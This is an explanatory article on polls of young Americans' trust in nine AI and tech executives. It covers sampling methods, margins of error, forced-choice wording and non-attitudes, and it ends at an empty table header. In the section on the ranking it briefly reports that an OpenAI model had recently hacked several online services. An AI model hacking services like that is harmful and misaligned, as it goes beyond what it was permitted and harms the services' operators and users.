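# Polls of AI company leaders and of young Americans' attitudes toward AI

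## How these polls work and whom they cover

Since 2025, American pollsters have asked the public whether it likes or trusts the leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, as they have long done with politicians. Over the same period, they have recorded a sharp fall in young adults' enthusiasm for AI itself. Readers usually see the results as a single percentage, which is easy to misread. For example, the headline of The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) doesn't mention age, although everyone surveyed was between 18 and 34. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how the pollster found its respondents, what it asked them and how old they were.

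### The nine executives

In August 2026, the business news channel CNBC and Generation Lab, a research company in Washington, D.C., published young Americans' ratings of eight chief executives and one chairman, Peter Thiel.

| Executive | Post in December 2026 | What the company makes or sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | The ChatGPT chatbot |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | The Claude chatbot |
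| Elon Musk | Chief executive, SpaceX | Rockets and satellites; also the Grok chatbot |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Facebook and Instagram; also the Meta AI chatbot |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google and its parent Alphabet | Google Search; also the Gemini chatbot |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Windows and office software; also the Copilot chatbot |
| Jensen Huang | President and chief executive, Nvidia | The chips on which much of the world's AI runs |
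| Alex Karp | Chief executive, Palantir | Data-analysis software for governments and companies |
| Peter Thiel | Chairman of the board, Palantir | As above |

Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* listed all nine under these posts in August 2026. Later or more official records exist for several of them. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) identified Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in September. Google's page *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) names Pichai as head of both Google and Alphabet, and *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) quoted him in the same role when Alphabet announced its third-quarter revenue. Palantir's annual report to the state of Florida, filed in March 2026, lists Karp as chief executive and Thiel as chairman (Florida Division of Corporations, *Detail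 by Officer/Registered Agent Name*).

The August ratings came three months before Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, filled in. The board recorded its unanimous vote to restore Huang on 22 November and announced it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026). The directors said that input from the US government had left them confident that Huang posed no national security risk, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*. Huang also took back the titles of president and director, according to Dotson (2026) in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*.

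### From a population to a percentage

A poll uses the answers of a few thousand people at most to estimate what millions think. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, documents each step of its polls, and its June 2026 survey shows how the process works.

Pew Research Center maintains a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then mails each one a letter with an incentive enclosed. The letter invites the adult with the next birthday, so the household doesn't choose who takes part. The response rate to the recruitment surveys was 12%, and 74% of the respondents Pew then invited to join the panel agreed. Of those who joined, 40% were still active at the time of the June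 2026 survey, and 86% of the panelists sampled for that survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

The cheaper alternative is an opt-in sample, made up of people who volunteer for online surveys, often for a reward. Their chance of selection is unknown, so the results depend on later corrections. Such samples are also more open to bogus respondents, meaning people or programs that answer insincerely or carelessly. Published notes on method do not always make clear which kind of sample a pollster used. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, gave the dates, sample size, mix of education and party, and margin of error for a Generation Lab poll of 18- to 34-year-olds published by the news site Axios. Talev called the sample representative but did not explain how Generation Lab found its 1,075 respondents.

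Between 22 and 28 June, 3,362 of Pew's panelists answered online and 126 by telephone, in English or Spanish. Each received between $5 and $20. Pew's researchers then checked for people who had left many questions blank or had always picked the first or last answer, and removed two.

Pollsters then weight the responses. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of them counts double. Pew weights on many traits at once, including age, education, race, region, religion, party, frequency of internet use and 2024 vote. It also weights on volunteering, which makes sense if people who volunteer are more likely to answer polls. Pew trims the most extreme weights so that a few respondents don't dominate the result. Weighting can correct only the imbalances that a pollster measures. If young people who are hostile to technology avoid online surveys, and none of the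 weighted traits captures that hostility, the poll will still underrepresent them.

A poll's final product is a table of questions and percentages, which pollsters call a topline. A good topline includes the exact wording of the questions, the answer choices and their order. For instance, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that some respondents were given "more excited than concerned" first and others "more concerned than excited", a precaution against people picking whichever answer comes first.

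### The margin of error

Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different results. The margin of error is the usual measure of that variation:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew the sample many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. Pollsters normally publish the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is largest.

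With 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. For a subgroup of 150, such as the Republicans in a poll of young adults, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/150), or 8.0 points, so a reported 50% is compatible with anything from 42% to 58%. The margin is somewhat smaller for results far from 50%. For a share of 80% among 1,000 people, it is 2.5 points.

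The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. Weighting makes a sample behave as if it were smaller, because a respondent who counts double adds less information than two separate people would. In Pew Research Center's February survey (2026), for example, 127 respondents had heard nothing at all about AI, but weighting reduced the effective size of that group to 97. That is a design effect of 1.3, which raises the margin of error from 8.7 to 10 percentage points.

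When a pollster publishes only the sample size and the margin of error, readers can rearrange the formula to calculate the design effect. The table shows the results for four polls from 2026: Talev's, Pew's from June and February, and one from May by CBS News (2026). *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Pew's February poll.

| Poll | Respondents | Margin with no design effect | Published margin | Implied design effect |
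|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talev, ages 18–34 | 1,075 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 1.0 |
| Pew Research Center, June, all adults | 3,488 | 1.66 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February, all adults | 5,119 | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| CBS News, May, all adults | 2,064 | 2.16 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

A design effect of 1.0 for the Generation Lab poll means either that its answers needed almost no weighting or that the published margin doesn't account for weighting. The second is more likely, since nearly every survey needs some weighting. With a design effect between 1.3 and 1.6, the true margin would be 3.4 to 3.8 points, which is still small compared with most of the results that made news.

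The difference between two polls is less certain than either poll's result, because both polls carry error. For two independent polls, the margin of error on the difference is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are their separate margins. If two polls of 1,000 people each have a margin of 3.1 points, the margin on the difference is 4.4 points. For two subgroups of 150 people it is 11.3 points, so even a ten-point change could be due to chance. In Pew's polls, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. If both polls had a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the change is 2.5 points, so the rise could also be due to chance.

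Net favourability is the favourable percentage minus the unfavourable percentage, both from the same poll. If 30% of 1,000 respondents view an executive favourably and 45% unfavourably, net favourability is −15 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points.

A poll's margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. Pew cautions that question wording and practical difficulties can also add error or bias. Opt-in samples are not drawn at random, so their published margins are at best a rough guide to how much the results would vary.

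### Liking, trust, concern and use

Reports on these polls often run together four things that a person can hold in almost any combination.

A favourability question asks respondents whether their opinion of a person is favourable or unfavourable. Their answers can reflect anything about the person, including politics, wealth, manner or products. They also depend on name recognition, the share of respondents who know who the person is. Other questions ask whether respondents approve of a particular event. YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026) asked Americans whether they approved or disapproved of Huang's return, and someone with no feelings about Huang could still have a view on that.

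*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that CNBC and Generation Lab asked a narrower question, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", with "trust" and "don't trust" as the answers. A respondent might admire Musk's rockets and still choose "don't trust". Another might choose it for Karp without knowing who he is. The word "hate" in Wilkins's title is therefore misleading, since the survey measured only trust on AI.

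People can be concerned about AI without having any executive in mind. Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and they can answer more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Small changes to such a question can reverse the impression the results give. In Talev's poll, 71% of 18- to 34-year-olds said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. That 71% includes people who were uncomfortable in 2025 and are just as uncomfortable in 2026, so the result is less encouraging for the industry than it may look.

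Finally, figures on AI use are based on reported behaviour and depend on the time span. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 said they ever use chatbots, while a third of adults under 50 said they do so daily. Talev's figure is 61% for ChatGPT alone in the past month. The polling company Gallup counts daily and weekly users together. These measures are not interchangeable, so a rise from one to another would not be evidence of a trend.

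### Three age ranges

"Young adults" in this field means people from about 18 to 34, but pollsters use different age ranges. Gallup surveys Gen Z, people born from 1997 to 2012, who were 14 to 29 in 2026. Pew reports on adults aged 18 to 29. Generation Lab covers ages 18 to 34.

If each year of age has about the same number of people, a quarter of the people in Gallup's age range are minors, most of them in school. This affects the results. Pan (2026) noted in *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* that Gen Z members still in school were more likely than Gen Z adults to use AI every week. At the older end, nearly three in ten people in Generation Lab's age range are 30 or older. Pew would group them with people in their forties, and many have been working for a decade.

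The upper age limit matters more for some questions than for others. If people aged 30 to 34 answer as Pew's whole 30-to-49 group does, extending Pew's youngest group to age 34 would lower its share of chatbot users from 66% to about 65% and its share of people more concerned than excited from 55% to about 54%. The age ranges are close to interchangeable on those two questions, but probably not on questions about homework or a first job.

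The ranges also differ over time because Gen Z is a fixed set of people who age together, while the group aged 18 to 29 keeps gaining new members and losing its oldest. A five-year trend in Pew's figures therefore compares partly different people, and may mix the effects of being young, being born in certain years, and living through events that affect everyone.

### Heavy use and growing wariness

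In February 2026, 66% of Americans under 30 said they use chatbots, compared with 61% of people in their thirties and forties, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of people 65 and over. McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that these figures had risen to 55% and 59% by June 2026. Wariness has grown fastest among adults under 30, even though that group uses the technology most. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans had become less positive about AI, young people most of all. Adults under 30 are now the most sceptical age group about AI's future impact, according to Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*.

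## The August 2026 poll of trust in nine executives

On 13 August 2026, CNBC published a Generation Lab poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 on politics, the economy and AI. The sample was 1,088 people, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. One set of questions covered who respondents trusted "to act responsibly on AI", and for each of the nine executives, more people chose "don't trust" than "trust".

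### How Generation Lab finds its respondents

People join Generation Lab's panel after seeing an advertisement from one of its recruitment accounts. Generation Lab promises them up to $5 or more per survey in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and most surveys take one to eight minutes.

CNBC and Generation Lab's *Youth & Money in the USA* (2023), an earlier study for the same client, describes the method more fully. Generation Lab picks geographic areas at random, with each area's chance proportional to its population, and recruits people there through social media and search platforms. This is meant to give everyone the same chance of selection. An area with twice as many people as another is twice as likely to be picked, but each of its residents is half as likely to be among a fixed number of recruits, so the two effects cancel out.

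That reasoning holds only if recruitment within each area is also random, which recruitment by advertisement can't be. The people who join are those who use the platform, notice the advertisement and like the idea of answering surveys for money. The result is an opt-in sample with a deliberate geographic spread. Generation Lab itself calls it a "non-probability panel" but maintains that it is as accurate as a probability panel. To prevent fraud, the company verifies phone numbers and email addresses, tracks location and uses digital fingerprinting, which recognises a device that has signed up before.

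For each study, Generation Lab draws a random sample from the panel and weights the answers, typically by age, gender, race and voting behaviour. It adjusts the weights to match census figures on one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. This account dates from 2023, so details may have changed by August 2026. TechRadar's article does not give the new poll's interview dates or weighting.

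Another Generation Lab project from the same summer suggests what such weighting can miss. American University (2026) published results from 1,031 people aged 18 to 34, surveyed online between 23 July and 1 August. The university's Sine Institute (2026) designed the survey and Generation Lab conducted the interviews. Only 35% of the respondents were under 25, yet 56% said they were enrolled in school or college, or would be by the autumn. Even if everyone under 25 was a student, nearly a third of those aged 25 to 34 must have been students too, which seems far too high. Either the panel has too many students or some people answered carelessly. If CNBC's sample had the same make-up, it would over-represent people who have yet to start a career, which matters for a question about AI and careers.

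### A margin of 2.97 points

The poll's stated margin of error is 2.97 percentage points. The simple formula for 1,088 people gives exactly that:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,088) = 0.0297

That does not allow for weighting, which raises the design effect above 1 unless the sample already matches the population. The design effect is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. If half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, it would be (0.25 + 2.25)/2 divided by 1, or 1.25. The 1,088 respondents would then give the same precision as about 870 unweighted respondents, and the margin of error would be 3.3 points.

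Generation Lab's other published margins don't appear to account for weighting either. The 2023 study had 1,039 respondents and a margin of 3.0 points, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample. Voters of Tomorrow's *Protect Democracy United* (2026) reported a margin of 2.13 points for a weighted survey of 2,027 people aged 18 to 29. The formula gives 2.18 points even for a perfect random sample of that size, so the published margin is slightly too small.

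As with the Axios poll, a realistic allowance for weighting would add less than a percentage point to the margin of error, too little to change the main results. Self-selection is a bigger worry because no formula based on sample size can measure it.

### The ratings

The trust figures in the table come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Each distrust figure is 100 minus the trust figure. The last column shows how other outlets reported distrust.

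| Executive | Trust | Don't trust | Distrust as reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 69% | 69%, about 70%, about 75% |
| Elon Musk | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 29% | 71% | 71%, about 70% |
| Jensen Huang | 26–29% | 71–74% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | 26% | 74% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | 24% | 76% | 75%, "more than three in four" |
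| Peter Thiel | 21% | 79% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | 19% | 81% | 81% |

Huang's range is an inference, because TechSpot placed him between Zuckerberg and Pichai without giving a number. TechRadar and Gizmodo both put distrust of him at about 70%, so the true figure is probably 71% or 72%.

Most of the disagreements come from rounding, but the one over Altman's figure does not. Wilkins reported 69% distrust, which matches TechSpot's 31% trust, and TechRadar and The News International gave roughly 70%. Only Gizmodo reported about 75%, which would drop Altman from second place to around the level of Pichai and Amodei. 凤凰网's *美媒最新调查* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site that quotes the presenter of CNBC's broadcast, also places Altman and Musk just behind Nadella. Gizmodo's figure is almost certainly a mistake, so 69% is the figure to use.

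### Two answers and no "don't know"

Trust and distrust add up to 100%, even for Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Thiel and Karp, whose trust figures come from TechSpot and distrust figures from Wilkins's article. So nobody appears in these results as unsure. Either the question had no "don't know" option, or the percentages exclude unsure respondents.

The rest of the poll suggests that the question about the executives was a forced choice. Walker (2026), in *Poll Demonstrates Nearly Half of Young Americans Back Democratic Socialism*, reported that 46% viewed democratic socialism favourably and 23% unfavourably. CNBC evidently kept the other 31%, who gave another answer or none, in the total, and it would be odd to leave such respondents out of the results for the executives. Generation Lab's survey for American University follows the same pattern. Its results include "don't know" where that was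 an option, and where there were only two answers, as on pride in "America as it is today", the two add up to 100%.

The lack of a "not sure" option could matter a great deal. In February, Generation Lab (2026) asked Democrats and independents for their opinion of ten possible presidential candidates and let them answer "not sure". Twenty percent were not sure even about Kamala Harris, a former vice president. The figure was 44% for Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and 79% for Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona. Some young adults probably have no view on whether Alex Karp will act responsibly on AI.

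People who have never heard of an executive will probably choose "don't trust", since few people trust a stranger with something important. In April, 45% of all US adults were unfamiliar with Huang, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026). If the same was true of young adults, and 28% of them chose "trust" in August, the published result fits both a high and a low level of trust among those who knew him. If everyone who didn't know him picked "don't trust", then 28 of the 55 in every 100 who did know him trusted him, or about half. If those who didn't know him picked at random, only about 10% of those who did know him trusted him.

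A "don't know" option would have drawn people away from both answers, so each percentage is best read as an upper limit. At most about 35% of these respondents trusted Nadella on AI, and at most about 65% distrusted him. The poll is therefore good evidence that few young adults trust these executives on AI, but weaker evidence that most actively distrust them.

If CNBC did remove unsure respondents, the percentages describe only people with an opinion. For example, if half the sample had no view of Karp, his 81% would be about 40% of all respondents, and the margin of error would grow to 4.2 points for the remaining 544 people.

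### Careers, rules and data centres

In the poll, 45% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on their careers. TechSpot, TechRadar and Gizmodo all reported that 10% expected a positive effect, but 凤凰网 reported that 30% thought AI would be at least somewhat helpful. The three matching reports may all derive from the same CNBC article, so their agreement doesn't confirm the 10% figure. Both figures could be right if, for example, 10% chose a strongly positive answer and another 20% a mildly positive one. In that case, 30% is the fair comparison with the 45%, provided that the 45% also combines strong and mild answers. Pessimists outnumber optimists on either figure, by more than four to one using 10% and by three to two using 30%.

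On regulation, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% said AI shouldn't be regulated. About three quarters of the sample therefore wanted someone outside the AI companies to set limits. This fits the low trust in the executives, and it is easier to interpret because respondents had several answers to choose from.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, were also unpopular, with 60% of respondents wanting construction to slow down and 15% wanting it to speed up. Wilkins noted that data centres seemed less unpopular than the executives, but warned that the questions were hard to compare. The comparison is misleading because a quarter of respondents chose neither "slow down" nor "speed up", while the trust question had no option for people who didn't want to take a side. Among those who took a side on data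 centres, 80% wanted a slowdown, about the same as the share who distrusted Karp.

### The claim that young people "hate" AI executives

The poll gave respondents no way to show how strongly they distrusted an executive, so it doesn't support the claim in Wilkins's headline that young people hate AI executives "so passionately". "Don't trust" could mean anything from a firm belief that an executive is dangerous to a mild lack of confidence, and it is also the sensible answer for someone who thinks no single person should be trusted with AI. Generation Lab's February questions about politicians at least separated "very unfavorable" from "somewhat unfavorable".

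Most respondents may have trusted none of the nine executives, but the published figures don't show this. Wilkins wrote that the vast majority didn't trust "any" of them, and 凤凰网 quoted CNBC's presenter as saying that 65% trusted no leader in the field. But 65% is the share who distrusted Nadella, and some of those people may have trusted Altman or Musk. The nine trust ratings add up to about 243%, so the average respondent trusted 2.4 of the nine. For 65% to have trusted nobody, everyone who trusted any of the others must also have trusted Nadella, and the remaining 35% must have trusted about seven of the nine on average.

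Several accounts also drew comparisons that the poll can't support. TechSpot wrote that distrust was "especially true among younger people", but nobody over 34 took part, and older adults might have given the same answers or harsher ones. TechRadar described young people as "increasingly" distrustful without citing any earlier ratings of the same executives. There is better evidence of an age difference in attitudes towards AI in general. Gallup's survey with Bentley University covered all adults, and young adults' views of how businesses use AI and of its effect on jobs had worsened especially sharply. A similar age gap in trust in the executives is plausible, but still a guess.

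The respondents were also gloomy about the economy. Walker reported that 78% described it as "bad", "very bad" or "couldn't be worse", and that 50% expected it to get worse, against 22% who expected it to improve. Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, told Talev that young people were "kind of thumbs-down on everything", though he was discussing the company's separate poll for Axios. Amodei, the Anthropic chief, similarly described the industry's problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with roots in decades of scepticism towards big institutions, in a post on X quoted by The News International.

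If they are right, a bank's chief executive or a senator might have been rated just as badly as Zuckerberg. CNBC's published ratings don't include anyone like that for comparison. But general gloom can't be the whole explanation, because twice as many respondents viewed democratic socialism favourably as unfavourably. A breakdown of the trust ratings by view of the economy would show whether the minority who were content with the economy also distrusted the executives.

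### The order of the names

General pessimism can't easily explain why Nadella finished 16 points above Karp. The poll asked the same respondents about all nine executives, with the same wording and the same two answer choices, so pessimism should have lowered every rating. In this respect, the ranking is more informative than the overall level of distrust.

Smaller gaps may be due to chance. Because the same people rated everyone, the margin on a gap depends on how many respondents trusted one executive but not the other. If *b* is the share who trusted only the first and *c* the share who trusted only the second, then:

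margin on the gap = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If trust in Altman were unrelated to trust in Musk, about 22% of respondents would have trusted only Altman and 21% only Musk, and the margin of error on the gap between the two executives would be 3.9 points. People who trust one executive probably tend to trust others, which reduces the margin, while weighting increases it. A gap of four or five points is a reasonable threshold for treating a difference in trust as real.

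By that standard Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang are tied, so the poll doesn't show that young people trust Altman more than Musk. Nadella is probably ahead of all four, though he leads Altman by only four points. Amodei is clearly behind Altman, by seven points, but is tied with Pichai and Thiel. Karp is last or tied for last with Thiel.

The reasons for the order are uncertain because the published results include no question about why respondents trusted or distrusted anyone. TechSpot linked the low ratings of the two Palantir executives to the company's work for US immigration authorities, the Pentagon and Israel. That is plausible, but scandal doesn't explain the rest of the list well. Altman came second even though, as TechSpot noted, an OpenAI model had recently hacked several online services. Fame doesn't explain the order well either, since Nadella ranked above Musk and Zuckerberg,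 who are much more famous. At the bottom of the list, however, a lack of fame may have increased the share of "don't trust" answers.

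## How answer options change an executive's rating

Four months before CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults to choose between "trust" and "don't trust", the polling company Verasight asked Americans of all ages about some of the same executives. Verasight's respondents could also say that they weren't familiar with the person, or that their opinion was neither favourable nor unfavourable. So many people chose one of these answers that Amodei, whom three quarters of young adults "distrusted" in August, had almost equal favourable and unfavourable ratings.

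### Verasight's results for four executives

Verasight surveyed 2,000 adults between 21 and 23 April 2026, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. It asked "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" and listed each name with a company, as in "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)". The figures below come from Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (all 2026), and from its page on Huang. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

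| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar | Net favourability | Favourable share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | 18.0% | 11.9% | 25.3% | 44.7% | +6 | 60% |
| Dario Amodei | 12.5% | 13.3% | 24.0% | 50.2% | −1 | 48% |
| Sam Altman | 17.7% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 30.6% | −10 | 39% |
| Elon Musk | 34.1% | 47.3% | 16.2% | 2.4% | −13 | 42% |

Half of adults said they didn't know Amodei, and nearly half of the rest had no opinion of him either way. The remaining quarter or so split almost evenly. His net rating was −1, which can't be distinguished from zero because the margin of error is about 2.3 points. Huang is the only one of the four with a clearly positive rating.

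The last two columns rank Musk and Altman differently. Musk has the lower net favourability, but Altman has the lower favourable share among people with an opinion. A simple formula connects the two measures:

net favourability = share with an opinion × (2 × favourable share among them − 1)

Altman's net rating is 0.455 × (2 × 0.389 − 1), or −10 points, and Musk's is 0.814 × (2 × 0.419 − 1), or −13 points. Opinion of Musk is no more lopsided than opinion of Altman, but nearly twice as many people have an opinion of Musk. A net rating close to zero can therefore mean either that the public is divided or that it has barely heard of the person.

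Pollsters' notes can add to the confusion about how people with no opinion are counted. In YouGov's *People and groups in the news* (2025), Musk has a net rating of −18 (35% favourable, 53% unfavourable). The note says that people with no opinion "are not included in the calculations", but they still count towards the 100%. Removing them would make his net rating −20.

Verasight also recorded how strongly people felt, which CNBC and Generation Lab did not. Thirty-five percent of adults had a very unfavourable opinion of Musk, compared with 17% for Altman, 7% for Amodei and 6% for Huang. The word "hate" may fit some of that 35%, but it poorly describes how Americans felt about Amodei, at least in April.

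### From 13% unfavourable to 76% distrust

In August, TechSpot's figures put distrust of Amodei at 76%. How much of the distance from Verasight's 13% could the missing answer options explain? Suppose that everyone with an unfavourable opinion in April would have said "don't trust", that everyone with a favourable one would have said "trust", and that the remaining 74.2% had to pick. To bring the total to 76%, the share of them choosing "don't trust" would have to be:

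(76 − 13.3)/74.2 = 84.5%

So about 84% of the people without a view would have to view Amodei unfavorably. The figure is about 76% for Altman and 84% to 86% for Huang, depending on which estimate of the August result is right.

The answer options alone can't explain the rise in distrust of Musk. Even if every adult without an opinion had said "don't trust", distrust would have reached only 66%, but the August figure was 70%.

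Age is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference, because Verasight's figures cover all adults and CNBC's respondents were 18 to 34. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), 67% of adults under 30 had an unfavourable view of Musk, compared with 53% of those aged 30 to 49 and 49% of people 50 and over. For Zuckerberg, the figures were 70%, 72% and 62%. The under-30 figures, collected at the start of 2025, are very close to the 70% and 71% who distrusted Musk and Zuckerberg on AI in August 2026. The forced choice may therefore have added little to the distrust recorded for these two men, whom almost everyone knows. Any inflation should be largest for executives such as Amodei and Huang, whom many people don't know.

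However, young adults don't rate every executive lower than older people do. In a May 2025 poll by the market research company EMI Research Solutions (2025), which used a five-point scale, 30% of people aged 25 to 34 viewed Altman favourably, compared with 12% of those 65 and over. The source is a vendor's blog post, and older people may have known less about Altman, but the result is a reason not to assume that young adults would have rated all four executives lower in Verasight's poll.

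The two polls also differ in wording, because CNBC and Generation Lab asked only about acting responsibly on AI. *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Ranks Highest In This Important Category, Poll Finds* (Vanian, 2018) describes a 2018 Harris poll that shows how far such a change can move a result. In that poll, 71% of respondents had confidence in Zuckerberg's ability to grow the company and innovate, and 76% had confidence in Nadella and in Pichai. Someone who thinks an executive is very good at building a company may, for that reason, be uneasy about what the company will do with AI. The 84% therefore illustrates how much the options could matter without estimating how much they did.

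The order of the names also changes. Among people with an opinion in April, Huang and Amodei did better than Musk and Altman. In August, Musk and Altman did as well as the other two or better. The August order is closer to the order of familiarity: 98% of adults were familiar with Musk, 69% with Altman, 55% with Huang and 50% with Amodei. Four names are too few to prove a link, and the August gaps between Altman, Musk and Huang could be due to chance. But Amodei's low August ranking could easily be due to obscurity, since people who had formed an opinion by April rated Amodei at least as favorably as Altman, and probably more so.

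### Opinions made up on the spot

People often answer survey questions about things they have never thought about. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes, a term that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Many people changed sides from one interview to the next. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally poorly, whereas if people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been easier to predict. Converse concluded that a small group had stable opinions and that the rest were answering as if at random, even though interviewers had told them that nobody was expected to have an opinion on everything.

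Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability, which would make the pollster partly responsible. A person with a real but moderate view may give opposite answers to a badly worded question on different days.

In experiments collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random half of a sample a question with an explicit "no opinion" choice and the other half the same question without it. Offering the choice typically moved about a fifth of the sample out of the other answers. When they asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone had heard of, roughly three in ten people gave an opinion if the choice was missing, and about one in ten did if it was offered.

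Two of their findings matter for the executives' ratings. People who gave an opinion on the obscure bill were mostly guessing from its name and their general outlook, so their answers were less random than the coin flips Converse described. And in most of the experiments, the balance between the two sides hardly changed when people without an opinion dropped out.

If Amodei's ratings had followed that second pattern, removing the extra options would have left about 52% against and 48% in favour. The August result was 76% against and 24% in favour. Differences in age and wording may explain some of the gap, but guessing could also explain a good deal of it. A respondent who has never heard of Amodei learns from the question that he is involved in AI, and can answer from a general outlook.

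In November 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted "the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety". The rows in its *National AI Toplines* (2025) have no labels, but the figures appear to be 12% trust, 70% distrust and 19% unsure. That would be 85% distrust among people who took a side, almost exactly the share of about 84% that the illustration for Amodei requires. The match is partly luck, since the poll covered likely voters of all ages and its sponsor campaigns on the issue. Still, it shows that such a share is realistic if people judge an unknown executive by the industry.

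Musk's ratings also suggest that people without a firm opinion tend to lean against technology executives. In January 2025, The Dispatch's *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025) had Musk at 43% favourable and 43% unfavourable, on a scale that included "heard of, no opinion". Within a few weeks of that poll, Pew, which offered no such option, had 42% and 54%. A year later, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) had 34% and 54%, with 13% choosing "don't know". Verasight, which offered a "neither" option, had 34% and 47% that April. The favourable share was nearly the same within each pair, so the extra neutral answers seem to have come almost entirely from people who would otherwise have answered unfavourably. Different pollsters ran these polls, so this is weaker evidence than a split-sample experiment.

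Pollsters have the strongest reason to offer "don't know" when many people haven't heard of the executive, because without it readers can't tell a notorious executive from an obscure one. But some people choose it to save effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that "no opinion" attracted less educated respondents and those who put little effort into the survey, and that it was more popular towards the end of a questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. On this view, many people who say "don't know" have a leaning, which a pollster fails to record by offering the option.

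Both arguments have some force. When young adults rate the head of an AI company they don't know, their answers reflect the industry's reputation, which would interest a legislator or an investor. Reporting those answers as a rating of Amodei attributes to him a reaction that any unknown AI executive might have received.

A "neither" option only partly solves the problem, because it groups people who have considered an executive and feel neutral with people who don't know enough to judge. About 24% or 25% of adults gave that answer for each of Amodei, Altman and Huang, although the three differ widely in name recognition. Some respondents may have chosen the middle of the scale for anyone they didn't care about.

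A better approach is to publish name recognition beside each rating. Accountable Tech (2020), another advocacy group, did this in a poll of attitudes to Facebook. In that poll, 20% viewed Zuckerberg favourably and 56% unfavourably, with 98% recognising his name. For Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second in command, the figures were 10%, 22% and 61%. Readers can see from the recognition figures that Sandberg's unfavourable rating was low partly because fewer people knew who she was.

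### Five polls of Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg's ratings are useful for studying how factors other than fame affect poll results, since only 6% of adults in Pew's survey had never heard of him. In 2025, five pollsters asked Americans their opinion of him and got very different results.

Pew surveyed its probability panel in the last days of January, the same week that YouGov (2025) surveyed its opt-in panel for The Economist. RMG Research followed with an online survey of registered voters, published as Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, sponsored two later polls. Public Policy Polling reached voters by text message and landline for its *National Survey Results* (2025), and Morning Consult conducted Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) online.

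| Poll | Dates in 2025 | Respondents | Favourable | Very favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
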